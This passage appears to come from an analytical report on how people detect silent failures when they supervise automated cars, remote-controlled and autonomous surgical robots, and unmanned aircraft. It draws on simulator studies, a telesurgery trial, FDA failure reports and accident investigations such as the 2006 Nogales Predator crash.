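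A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian looks, at first, just like a car that is about to brake for one. The driver can tell them apart only after the moment for normal braking has passed, which helps explain why people with at least eight seconds of warning left themselves so little time. Earlier research on adaptive cruise control, which Mole and colleagues describe, similarly found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. One model that reproduces this delay assumes that the driver predicts how the automation will behave and discounts whatever they expect to see. The driver expects the car ahead to grow larger in the windscreen, because the automation normally lets it grow a little before braking.

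A driver who notices a steering failure in time may still leave the lane. In earlier laboratory studies that Mole and colleagues review, drivers responded to obvious, critical steering failures within about one to two seconds, but their steering could take considerably longer to stabilise.

A worse result at a remote station than in these studies can't simply be attributed to distance, because the tasks may also differ. Supervisors of Lin's remote arm failed in 9 percent of runs, while drivers in the moving simulator missed about 15 percent of hazards. This gap isn't evidence that distance improves detection, since the robot waited for approval while the car kept moving, and the two groups had different errors to find.

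The drivers watched a projected picture and could not get hurt, so in some respects they were like remote operators with a very good link. The in-vehicle experiments still show that people miss silent failures, or respond late, even without a remote link. Poor detection at a remote station is therefore not in itself evidence that distance caused it.

### Why better automation can be harder to supervise

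All of these experiments made failures common. Mole's participants could expect one every 15 seconds, and Lin's in every run. A supervisor of a mature driverless car might wait for months. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, set out why this matters. The failures that get through are the product of two quantities:

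failures that get through = machine's failure rate × share that the supervisor misses

If failures become rarer, the supervisor will have less reason to watch and less practice in recognising them, and so may miss a larger share.

Suppose a car's software fails 100 times per million kilometres and its supervisor misses 5 percent of the failures, so five go unnoticed. The company then improves the software so that it fails only 10 times per million kilometres, but the supervisor now misses 60 percent of the failures. Six go unnoticed, so the car is slightly less safe than it was before the improvement.

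| Failures per million km | Share missed | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 |

The last row shows that this can't continue indefinitely, because a supervisor can't miss more than 100 percent of failures. Once the software fails fewer than five times per million kilometres, the car is safer than it was at the beginning even if the supervisor misses every failure. The danger is at intermediate failure rates, when failures are rare enough that the supervisor stops paying attention but still too common for the car to go unsupervised.

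How far the middle extends depends on how good the supervisor was at first. The drivers in the moving simulator missed about 15 percent of failures, and that share could rise at most about sevenfold, to 100 percent. If the software failed less than one-seventh as often, in the same ways, fewer failures would get through even if the drivers missed every one. The middle extends further for an excellent supervisor, whose share of missed failures starts lower and could multiply many more times. This reasoning also holds only if the remaining failures are no more dangerous than the ones the company has fixed, which may not be true if engineers fix the easy cases first.

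The missed share probably rises for two reasons. The first is that a sensible supervisor demands stronger evidence when failures are rare, because most suspicions then turn out to be false alarms. In the earlier example of a supervisor with three senses, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.1 percent raised the share of faults missed on a single look from 47 to 91 percent. This would happen even to a supervisor who never got bored. This effect alone wouldn't outweigh a tenfold improvement in the software, because the number of missed faults would still fall from 47 to about 9 for every 100 faults the old software produced.

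The outcome would probably get worse only if the supervisor also stopped looking. Researchers distinguish a decline in vigilance, the gradual loss of attention during a long watch, from complacency, in which even an alert supervisor checks less because they trust the machine.

Gerling Konrad and colleagues measured attention in Sydney, where seven people took turns as the safety driver of a car over 25 laps of a route. A camera recorded which way each person's head was pointing, and software compared this with the positions of the pedestrians and vehicles that the car had detected. The researchers classed attention as low on 10 laps and reported that it fell as people became used to the technology.

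This is suggestive, but familiarity with the route could explain it as well as trust in the car could. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) note in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* that people sometimes drive without awareness on roads they know well. The software also sorted the laps into two groups by similarity, so "low" means lower than on the other laps, not that the driver would have missed a failure. Williams found no significant sign of complacency in his 40-minute drone flights. Better automation can make supervision worse overall, as the arithmetic shows, but these experiments don't establish how often that happens.

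### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Companies want each supervisor to look after several vehicles, which divides attention further. A common way to estimate the limit uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run by itself before it needs help, and interaction time is how long the supervisor takes to help it. While one vehicle runs by itself, the supervisor can attend to others, so the largest number that one person can serve is:

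vehicles per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 represents the vehicle that the supervisor has just finished helping. If each vehicle runs for 600 seconds between requests and each request takes 60 seconds, the supervisor can help ten others before the first needs help again, so the limit is 11 vehicles.

The interaction time has to include the time the supervisor needs to understand the scene. If rebuilding situation awareness adds 30 seconds, each request takes 90 seconds and the limit falls from 11 vehicles to 600/90 + 1, or about 7.7. In practice, the supervisor can handle seven vehicles, about a third fewer than without the delay.

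Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that requests never overlap. With 11 vehicles, the supervisor would have no spare time. If the running times and 60-second interactions instead follow exponential distributions with the same averages, standard queueing theory gives an average wait before the supervisor begins to help of a little over two minutes with 11 vehicles and about 38 seconds with six. A 38-second wait may be acceptable for a car parked at the kerb, but not for one blocking a fire engine.

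Experiments have produced a wide range of limits on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) in which people redirected missiles in flight while answering messages, and performance declined beyond 16 missiles. Earlier studies had found a similar limit for air traffic controllers, who could handle 17 aircraft well. Other researchers found lower limits for unmanned aircraft, and the limit generally falls as the vehicles require more manual control. Feng's view that monitoring already suffers at four vehicles does not necessarily conflict with these findings, because she was describing people who monitor vehicles, while Cummings and Guerlain counted how many missiles people could command.

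The formula has the same restriction. Neglect time ends when the vehicle requests help, but a vehicle that fails silently sends no request. The formula assumes that nobody needs to watch between requests, which is when a silent failure would do its damage. A company could stay well within the limit and answer every request promptly while nobody was watching a car that was about to hit something.

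Whether a supervisor notices a silent failure depends mainly on how often they look at each vehicle. Suppose a supervisor with no requests to answer looks at each video feed in turn for 5 seconds, and a failure is visible for 10 seconds before it causes harm. With 11 vehicles, a full round takes 55 seconds. The supervisor sees some of the failure if it begins during the 5-second look at that vehicle or in the 10 seconds before that look, which gives a chance of 15/55, or 27 percent. The chance is 75 percent with four vehicles and 100 percent with two.

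A supervisor can also see a failure briefly without noticing it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe a well-known type of experiment on "change blindness", in which people see a scene, then a blank screen, then the same scene with something added or removed. They often miss the change, even when it is large. In ordinary driving, people usually notice a change because they see the object move, but a supervisor who returns to a feed after looking at ten others has missed that movement. To notice that a car has drifted half a metre to the left in the last minute, the supervisor has to remember where it was or know where it should be.

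### Delay and silent failure together

None of these experiments varied the delay or the picture quality while the automation failed without warning. A search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no experiment that did, but older studies or studies published only in journals may exist. *Introducing ROADS*, a typical case, tested ways for 23 people to guide automated vehicles past roadworks but left delay and extra feedback for the operator outside its scope.

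Williams came closest to running the missing experiment. He removed sound and made the drone's heading control fail, but his participants knew that a warning would follow.

A realistic version of the missing experiment would also take a long time. If a remote link raised the share of missed failures from 15 to 30 percent, researchers would need roughly 118 failures with the link and 118 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If failures were kept rare, at one per four-hour shift, the experiment would take 236 shifts, or 944 hours of watching. At Mole's rate of one failure every 15 seconds, it would take about an hour, but the participants would know that something was about to go wrong.

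## Trials and failure reports from surgery

Observing rare failures in a simulator would take hundreds of hours, but surgery already has records of some. American surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations between 2000 and 2013, and thousands of reports of what went wrong are public. These reports come mostly from ordinary robotic surgery, where the console is near the patient. In telesurgery trials the surgeon is far from the patient, but the trials are small and almost nothing has failed in them.

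### Remote operations on models and animals

In *Technical evaluation of robotic tele-cholecystectomy* (2023), Ebihara, Hirano and colleagues had eight expert surgeons remove the gallbladder from an artificial organ model twice, once with a robot at Hokkaido University Hospital, where the surgeons sat, and once with a robot 250 kilometres away in Kushiro. The console stood outside the operating room, so the surgeons didn't know which robot they were controlling. Over an ordinary commercial line, the total delay for encoding, the round trip and decoding averaged 8 milliseconds. The median operation took 620.5 seconds locally and 625.5 remotely.

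The left-hand instrument, however, travelled 8.7 metres in the remote operations and only 5.9 in the local ones. Ebihara and colleagues attribute this to overshoot, in which surgeons move too far because the picture lags behind their hands, but that is hard to believe with a delay of only 8 milliseconds. An instrument moving at 100 millimetres per second covers 0.8 millimetres in that time, so overshooting and returning adds 1.6 millimetres. To account for the extra 2.8 metres, a surgeon would have to do this nearly three times a second throughout the operation. Chance or some difference between the two robots seems more likely, especially as this was the only one of eight measures that differed significantly.

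Chia, Suda and colleagues report in *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* that surgeons in Singapore have also removed part of the stomach from three live pigs in Toyoake, Japan, about 5,000 kilometres away. The total delay was 107 milliseconds, of which the network contributed 77. The operations took between 151 and 203 minutes, with little blood loss and no complications at the time. The team killed the pigs immediately afterwards, so they could not have detected a later leak where the surgeons had joined the stomach to the bowel.

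The same team compared delays of 107 to 132 milliseconds, but only for stitching on a synthetic model. Three surgeons did the task three times on each of four networks. The median time was 74 seconds on both the slowest network and one of the fastest. Nine attempts per network could easily be too few to show the effect of a difference as small as 25 milliseconds, and nobody did the task without delay for comparison.

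### A randomised trial in patients

The best evidence from patients comes from *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to telesurgery or local robotic surgery. The patients needed their prostate or part of a kidney removed. In telesurgery, the surgeon and patient were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres apart, and the average round-trip network delay was 20.1 to 47.5 milliseconds, depending on the route.

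An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps, caused no obvious injury to large blood vessels or neighbouring organs, finished without a switch to another method, and was not postponed because of a system fault. Switching from telesurgery to the local console therefore counted as a failure, even if the patient was unharmed.

Nine patients withdrew, four from the telesurgery group and five from the local group, because they lacked confidence in Chinese-made robots or in telesurgery. Most of them chose an operation with a da Vinci robot instead. All 32 remaining telesurgery operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The main analysis lists success for all 36 telesurgery patients and 34 of the 36 local patients, but these figures include statistically estimated outcomes for the patients who withdrew.

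A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin chosen in advance, here 10 percentage points in the probability of success. In the Bayesian version, researchers combine their prior assumptions with the results to calculate the probability that any shortfall is smaller than the margin.

For telesurgery, this probability was 99 percent. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points in favour of telesurgery, with a 95 percent credible interval from 3 points worse to 15 points better. Among the patients who had the planned surgery, the interval was from 0.1 points worse to 3 points better. That is surprisingly narrow for 63 operations, probably largely because of the statistical model. A simpler calculation, which starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, gives a lower limit of about 6 points worse. This is still within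 the margin, so the main conclusion holds.

The margin is generous, though. If local surgery succeeded 98 percent of the time, telesurgery could succeed only 89 percent of the time and still qualify. The researchers had no earlier telesurgery trial to guide them, so they considered the early record of the da Vinci robot, whose success rates in clinical reports ranged from 79.2 to 96.5 percent. The surgical teams also judged success themselves and knew which method they had used, which could bias their judgments. They limited this risk by following criteria set in advance and keeping videos, but the paper's listed affiliations include the manufacturer of the robot used in the trial.

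Surgeons reported a lower workload in telesurgery, with a median score of 29 compared with 48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surgeons' ratings may have been influenced by knowing which method they were using. The reported adjusted difference of −6.26 lies outside its confidence interval of −31.52 to −6.41, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The trial provides little evidence about longer delays or less experienced surgeons. Its longest average network delay was less than half the strictest limit from the simulator experiments, although the network figure excludes the time taken by cameras, computers and screens. Everyone operating had done more than 500 robotic procedures and had been taught in person by a senior member of the team. A hospital with a satellite link, or with surgeons new to the robot, may not get the same results.

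The evidence on rare failures is even weaker. With no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 percent (one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit). If the link failed in 1 percent of operations, there would be a 72 percent chance of seeing no failures in a trial of this size.

No telesurgery operation switched to local control, and the researchers report no failure of the link. On average, each route lost between 0 and 1.5 video frames per operation. The only unsuccessful case was in the local group, where equipment crushed an external cable before the patient was ready for anaesthesia. The patient had successful surgery three days later.

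The trial therefore contains no example of a surgeon noticing, or missing, a fault during a remote operation. It is also a poor test of the remote surgeon's own ability to notice one, because someone else might well have noticed first if the link had deteriorated. Engineers inspected the lines beforehand, a separate team monitored the system, and software recorded delay and lost frames to give early warning of trouble. A surgeon beside the patient could take over at a second console.

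### What the failure reports contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report to it, while doctors and patients can choose to. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to extract and classify the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions.

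The table shows five main kinds of malfunction. A report can fall into more than one. "Converted" means that the team finished the operation without the robot.

| Malfunction | Reports | Reports filed as injuries | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 2.4% |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 1.6% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 8.6% |
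| System errors | 536 | 23 | 61.6% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 52.7% |

Some of the "unintended operation" reports describe movements that the surgeon did not command or could not stop. The category also includes instruments that the system did not recognise or that didn't work, so the number of uncontrolled movements must be smaller than 1,078. Another 5,092 reports fall into a mixed category that includes damaged cables, so broken cables like the one in the earlier hypothetical example do occur in practice.

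System errors and video problems led to conversion far more often than the other faults, partly because a surgeon can't continue if the robot has shut down or the surgeon can't see. These faults are also the hardest to miss. A system error is by definition one the robot has detected, and the robot then stops until someone resets it or abandons the robotic procedure.

Arcing, unlike a system error, can happen while the instrument otherwise works normally. Some instruments carry an electric current to cut tissue or seal blood vessels, and if the insulating cover tears, current can jump to nearby tissue. About 17 percent of arcing reports were injuries, compared with 4 percent for system errors. Differences in reporting could produce this gap even if quiet faults were no more dangerous. A system error interrupts the operation whether or not it harms anyone, so people have a reason to report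 it, while a torn cover that harms nobody may go unreported because nobody finds the tear.

A fault that is easy to notice can still lead to harm if the response to it goes wrong. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a heart or chest operation in which an electronic component failed and the robot reported an unrecoverable error. The surgeon worked the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the gas that held the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The researchers name poor training and troubleshooting procedures as contributing causes.

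The reports are not a reliable measure of how often surgical robots fail. There were fewer than 0.6 reports per 100 operations, including 0.46 reports of malfunctions, but studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3 percent of operations, about six times as many. The number of reports also depends on reporting practices and publicity. It averaged about 0.55 per 100 operations between 2004 and 2011, then reached about 1 per 100 in 2013, after the manufacturer had changed how it reported broken cables and the press had begun to cover the robot's safety. Injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant from 2007, which suggests that the robots had not suddenly become more dangerous.

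Causes are harder still to establish. Reports up to 2012 attribute half of the 86 deaths they describe to the inherent risks of surgery and give no cause for nearly a third. Of 410 injury reports, 62 percent involved a malfunction, but the malfunction didn't necessarily cause the injury. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025), a more recent review of published studies, also concludes that injuries from technical failures are uncommon and notes that data on malfunctions are still limited.

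### Who notices first

Alemzadeh and colleagues did not classify the reports by who first noticed the problem. The reports may not be a good source for this, because manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98 percent of them, so most accounts reached the FDA second-hand. Staff found 1,019 of the 9,377 malfunctions before the operation began, when the surgeon might not have been at the console. For the other malfunctions, one can only infer who was in a position to notice.

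The robot detects a system error first and alerts people. The surgeon notices at once if the console picture fails, but the bedside team is likely to notice first if only the assistant's screen fails. The surgeon can see an uncommanded movement of an instrument tip as long as the tip is in the camera's view. The bedside team can see the arms outside the patient, so they are better placed to spot an arm pressing against the patient's body or hitting another arm.

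Whether anyone notices a broken instrument depends on where the piece goes. The surgeon may see it fall, or the assistant may find the damage when taking the instrument out. Sometimes neither notices. *When seconds matter*, a review of emergencies in robotic surgery, reports that fragments have remained unrecognised until a scan after the operation or a later review of the case. It recommends inspecting the instrument's jaws at every exchange and again at the end. Only someone at the bedside can handle the instrument, so this check does not depend on the surgeon's view.

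A stapler fault is a clearer example of a silent failure. Surgeons use staplers to seal a blood vessel before cutting it. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci, recalled one type of staple cartridge after reports of incomplete staple lines on blood vessels. In these cases the robot had indicated that the stapler had fired completely. Intuitive received one report of a patient dying during surgery with this cartridge and four other reports of incomplete staple lines associated with bleeding.

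The indication was worse than no information because it gave the surgeon a reason to stop checking. The surgeon could discover the mistake by inspecting the staple line or seeing blood. The bedside team had no obvious advantage, since they were looking at the same camera picture. The recall shows that such failures happen, but five reports can't establish how often surgeons caught an incomplete line before it bled.

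Faults can also affect what the bedside team sees. An FDA (2026) recall notice describes a software error in the da Vinci 5 that can remove interface content from an external monitor or the monitor on the equipment tower. A surgeon whose own display still worked might not realise the assistant had lost this information unless the assistant mentioned it.

In telesurgery, the bedside team's observations also have to reach the surgeon over a link. The Chinese trial used dedicated lines for the robot and a separate 5G wireless connection for conversation. If only the conversation link fails, the surgeon can still operate but can no longer hear a nurse say that a robot arm is pressing on the patient. Someone in the room would then have to stop the robot. A trial could disconnect the audio during an operation on a model and measure how long the surgeon takes to notice.

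### Robots that operate by themselves

If a robot chooses its own movements, the surgeon has to notice bad choices as well as equipment faults. Such robots are still rare in hospitals, since most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has stitched bowel in live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in four animals it placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live tests it placed only 66.28 percent of stitches correctly at the first attempt. These findings are compatible because a robot can produce an even row by retrying the stitches it misplaces, but a supervisor would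 have seen about one stitch in three go wrong at first.

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot at Johns Hopkins University to carry out a longer sequence. It performed one part of a gallbladder removal, placing clips on the tubes that connect to the gallbladder and cutting between them. The robot completed the task without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which had been used in training. The team had removed the organs from the animals, so there was no breathing or bleeding. The robot was slower than a human surgeon, according to the trade publication Electronics360.

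The robot has a learned high-level planner that generates instructions in ordinary language from the scene, and a learned low-level controller that turns them into movements. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the planner produces a task instruction, a correction such as moving the left gripper closer, and a flag that determines which of the two the controller follows. To teach the robot to recover, the researchers deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to continue. They recorded about 18,000 demonstrations in total on more than 30 gallbladders.

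The 100 percent success rate means that the robot finished every task, but it still made mistakes. In the project's videos, it misses the gallbladder with its gripper, overshoots with the clip applier, and aims a clip at both tubes when it should clip only one. Each time, the planner corrects it. The robot also worked when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, although dye doesn't keep flowing and hide the tube as blood from an artery would. Eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31 percent, by the same calculation as for the telesurgery trial.

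Later work has turned to other tasks and to the data used for training. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots trained by imitation as assistants that follow the surgeon's thread during stitching, and concluded that such assistance is feasible. *SurgVIL* (2026) aims to train surgical robots on openly available videos, and *Surgical WAM* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of training data they need.

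A surgeon supervising a robot like SRT-H would have to distinguish errors the robot is about to correct from those it isn't. Suppose the robot makes five errors in each operation and its planner catches 95 percent of them. Over four operations, the surgeon would see 20 errors and the robot would correct 19. The surgeon would learn that waiting is usually right, much as drivers in the simulator experiments waited for the car to brake. But the robot can't undo a cut, so the surgeon has to intervene before the scissors close.

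The most dangerous error would probably be the planner's own. If it mistakes the main bile duct for the tube it should cut, the controller may carry out the instruction perfectly, with movements as smooth as in a successful operation. The planner is also unlikely to raise the correction flag. To catch the error, the surgeon needs to identify the anatomy independently and compare it with what the robot is about to do. The written instructions could help, because the surgeon can read that a cut is planned before the robot makes it. They would help less if they named the right tube while the instrument approached the wrong one.

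Self-correction can also hide a gradual fault. If an instrument's cable slackens, the robot may overshoot more often but correct itself each time, so every step still succeeds. A rise in corrections, say from two per operation to ten, would give the same kind of warning as the controller's effort in the steering example.

The Johns Hopkins researchers want such robots to accept spoken corrections from a surgeon, which would make it easier to intervene. Their experiment didn't test whether a surgeon would notice when a correction was needed, because the robot worked without intervention. Testing that would require a robot that sometimes chose the wrong tube, surgeons who didn't know when it would do so, and a count of how often they stopped it in time.

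## Accident investigations of unmanned aircraft

The surgical failure reports rarely show who noticed a fault first. Aircraft accident investigators can often learn more about this, because they can compare recorded flight data with what the crew remember seeing and doing. A well-documented example is the crash of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006, the first unmanned aircraft crash that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

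### The Nogales crash

The aircraft was patrolling the Mexican border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. A pilot from the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from a control station at an airfield in Sierra Vista. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, describes two nearly identical consoles in the station. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other, but either could control the aircraft.

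Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or its camera. At the flying console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed it, and the aft position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. At the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle, which locked the iris. If a pilot transferred control to that console without first moving the lever forward, the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

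The consoles were also unreliable. Werfelman (2007), in *Reining in the UAs*, reports nine lockups in the three months before the accident, including two before this flight took off. The technician got the consoles working that evening by swapping their main processor cards. He had few spare parts, so he did not replace the suspect card.

The accident pilot began a two-hour shift at 3 a.m. Shortly afterwards, his lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the NTSB's factual report, describes what followed. The pilot told the agent that he needed the other console, and the agent left the station. The pilot checked the ignition and the stability system, but in his hurry he skipped the checklist, which required him to match the lever positions on the two consoles. The agency's procedures called for the technician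 to help with the checklist as a co-pilot, but the technician didn't. When the pilot switched consoles, the lever on the second one was in the middle position, and the fuel valve closed.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. At some point he phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. He then shut down the ground data terminal, which carried the radio link, to trigger the aircraft's lost-link procedure. The aircraft should have climbed to 15,000 feet and followed a preset route until contact returned. Without engine power it could not climb, and it soon sank too low for the radio link to work.

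The instructor arrived soon after the pilot shut down the terminal. He saw that the controls were in the wrong position but could not restore contact. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. The border agency had approved him to fly only with an instructor present. The NTSB also lists the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance and the agency's inadequate oversight as factors.

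Werfelman reports that the pilot had 3,571 flight hours, including 519 on the older Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. The Predator A's consoles had no condition levers to match, so flying it could not have taught him this step.

### What the pilot could perceive

The pilot noticed that something was wrong but did not find the cause. The flying console normally showed engine data over the forward view and turned them red if the engine failed. Camera operators did not need these graphics, so the second console did not show them when the pilot moved there. A lower screen did show engine data, but among several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by importance.

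An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought the aircraft had lost its satellite connection. He may have been partly right, because with the engine stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery and shut down some equipment to save power, including satellite communications. If so, he had noticed a consequence of the engine failure and mistaken it for the whole problem.

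The pilot also could not easily tell whether the second console had frozen. Recorded data showed that it was working, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a very similar aircraft after a change of operating positions cut off its fuel.

A pilot on board would probably have noticed the engine failure at once. *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008) lists the signs of engine failure in aircraft with pilots on board, including changes in engine noise, vibration and the feel of the controls. All of these were missing at the ground station. Williams points out that an engine failure is not always obvious even on board, particularly when the aircraft has several engines, but the Predator B has only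 one.

Williams adds that when the engine stopped, the nose dipped briefly before the automation stabilised the descent. The pilot saw the dip through the nose camera but took it for a loss of the data link. Williams suggests that the pilot's experience in ordinary aircraft led him to expect changes in sound and motion when an engine failed. This is plausible, but he also had a simpler reason to suspect the link or the console, since one console had just locked up.

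The stabilised descent was a mild form of masking, although the altitude kept falling.

The pilot at Nogales might not have noticed that the fuel valve was closed even from on board the aircraft. The crew of Air France flight 447 misunderstood their situation despite being in the cockpit. The decisive clue at Nogales was a lever in the control station, which the instructor spotted soon after he walked in. The loss of sound and motion made the diagnosis harder, but a clear engine warning or a second person running the checklist might have been enough to reveal the problem. The link's delay probably mattered very little, because an air traffic controller told the pilot at about 3:40 that radar contact was lost and the aircraft did not hit the ground until about 3:50.

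### Missing cues in other accidents

To compare pilots on board with pilots on the ground, Williams used aviation guidance, expert advice and a questionnaire to manufacturers. Counting the cues he lists for five abnormal events gives the following totals:

| Event | Cues on board | Cues at a ground station |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 6 | 2 |
| Icing | 6 | 1 |
| Stall (loss of lift) | 6 | 2 |
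| Turbulence | 4 | 2 |
| Unusual attitude | 4 | 1 |

The ground-station total for stalls may be too high. It includes an audible warning, but Williams writes elsewhere in the report that unmanned aircraft indicate a stall only through visual displays.

The counts do not measure how useful each cue is, but most of the missing cues are sounds and sensations that a pilot can notice without looking at the right part of a screen. Screens can also fail to show that a value is nearing its limit. A traditional dial has coloured arcs that show how close the needle is to danger, but some ground stations show only a number that turns red once it is out of range. This is especially a problem when a fault develops slowly.

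Bodily sensations can also mislead pilots. Williams cites an FAA estimate that disorientation causes 5 to 10 percent of general aviation accidents and that 90 percent of those accidents are fatal. A pilot sitting still on the ground largely avoids this danger.

Williams went back to the military reports behind his 2004 summary and judged whether a lack of sensory information had contributed to each accident. He reported the accidents in which it had as a percentage of all accidents and as a percentage of those related to human factors. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the proportion of all accidents that he had linked to human factors.

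| Aircraft | Accidents related to human factors | Missing cues, share of all accidents | Missing cues, share of human-factors accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 28% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Shadow | 21% | 16.6% | 80% |
| Hunter | 47% | 18.8% | 40% |
| Predator | 67% | 16.7% | 25% |

The Shadow's 80 percent represents four of only five accidents, so judging one accident differently would have changed the figure by 20 percentage points. The Pioneer figure may be too low. Many Pioneer accidents began with electrical or mechanical failures, and the reports did not record how quickly the pilots noticed or whether an earlier warning would have helped.

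Williams also compares his results with a 2005 study by Tvaryanas and colleagues, which found problems with instruments and sensory feedback in 26.5 percent of the Predator accidents it reviewed. His own figures are 25 percent when only human-factors accidents are counted and 16.7 percent for all Predator accidents. He calls the two studies' results very similar, which is true only of the 25 percent. Tvaryanas and colleagues found less evidence of these problems in other services' aircraft, whose pilots did not need experience in ordinary cockpits. They suggested that Air Force pilots were more likely to notice what was missing because they had flown with it.

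Studies of unmanned aircraft accidents make it likely that missing cues contributed to some of them, but can't show how many accidents those cues would have prevented. In a later simulator experiment, participants who could hear the engine did not respond better to heading failures.

### Take-offs and landings over a satellite link

Cummings makes a stronger claim about delay in *What Military Drones Can Teach Self-Driving Cars* (2026), the IEEE Spectrum article that Axios summarises. She writes that remote take-offs and landings with a delay of about two seconds had 16 times the accident rate of fighter jets on the same missions.

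A two-second delay very likely does harm. If the two seconds cover the round trip and the pilot's own effective delay is 0.3 seconds, the crossover model's limit for stable control is one full oscillation every 9.2 seconds. Just before touchdown, a pilot has only a few seconds to raise the nose and settle the aircraft onto the runway, so a remote pilot would barely have time to see the result of one correction, let alone make another.

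Comparing unmanned aircraft with fighters does not isolate the effect of delay, because fighter pilots could also hear the aircraft and feel it move, flew more mature designs, and used controls designed for a person on board. Axios mentions a case in which drone operators shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile. Better controls could have prevented that mistake even with the same delay.

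Training also differed. In research reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force lieutenant colonel Robert Herz attributed 71 percent of Predator accidents from 2003 to 2006 to human error. He said the Air Force had sent pilots to war with the "bare minimum training required".

The factor of 16 is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per flight hour or per landing. Suppose a drone flies for 14 hours, as the Nogales aircraft typically did, and a fighter for three and a half. If the drone is 16 times as likely to crash on each flight, its crash rate per hour is only four times as high.

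Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes an officer named Montgomery, who gave a rate of about 6.6 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the whole MQ-1 Predator fleet. If fighters had one-sixteenth of that rate, as Cummings's ratio implies, they would have one accident in about 242,000 hours. Montgomery said that an average F-16 wing flew about 15,000 hours a year in combat, so a wing would go about 16 years between accidents. That interval seems too long for fighters, which suggests that the ratio does not describe the whole Predator fleet at that time. It could still be right for an earlier period, or for take-offs and landings alone.

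Montgomery called the comparison with F-16s unfair because Predators flew so much more. More flying could explain a large number of crashes, but not a high rate per flight hour. His better argument was that the Predator's crash rate was falling faster than the F-16's had when the F-16 was new.

The Air Force dealt with the delay by dividing each flight between two crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor* describes a squadron in Southwest Asia that flew Predators within 25 miles of its base, while pilots in Nevada took over beyond that distance. The squadron's commander, Major Craig Babbitt, said a six-second satellite delay was the only reason the Nevada crews did not fly the entire mission. His figure is three times Cummings's, perhaps because the two refer to different equipment or different parts of the loop.

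Local crews removed the satellite delay from take-off and landing, but human error continued to cause accidents. Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist who assisted the Air Force Research Laboratory, found that equipment problems were the main cause of Predator accidents from 1997 to 2006. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he attributed 83 percent of more recent accidents to human error. He named gaps in skill and knowledge, narrowly focused attention and poor crew coordination as the main problems.

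His findings seem to conflict with Herz's 71 percent, because the periods overlap. Equipment failures in the earlier years or different definitions could explain the difference. The Nogales crash, for example, could be classified as an equipment failure or a human error, because a console malfunctioned and a skipped checklist then led to the accident.

Splitting the flight also introduced a handover. In one MQ-9 accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, the local crew took over but failed to send the aircraft a new lost-link route. When interference from another ground transmitter broke the link, the aircraft still had the mission crew's route but not enough fuel to fly it and return. It crashed two hours and 13 minutes later.

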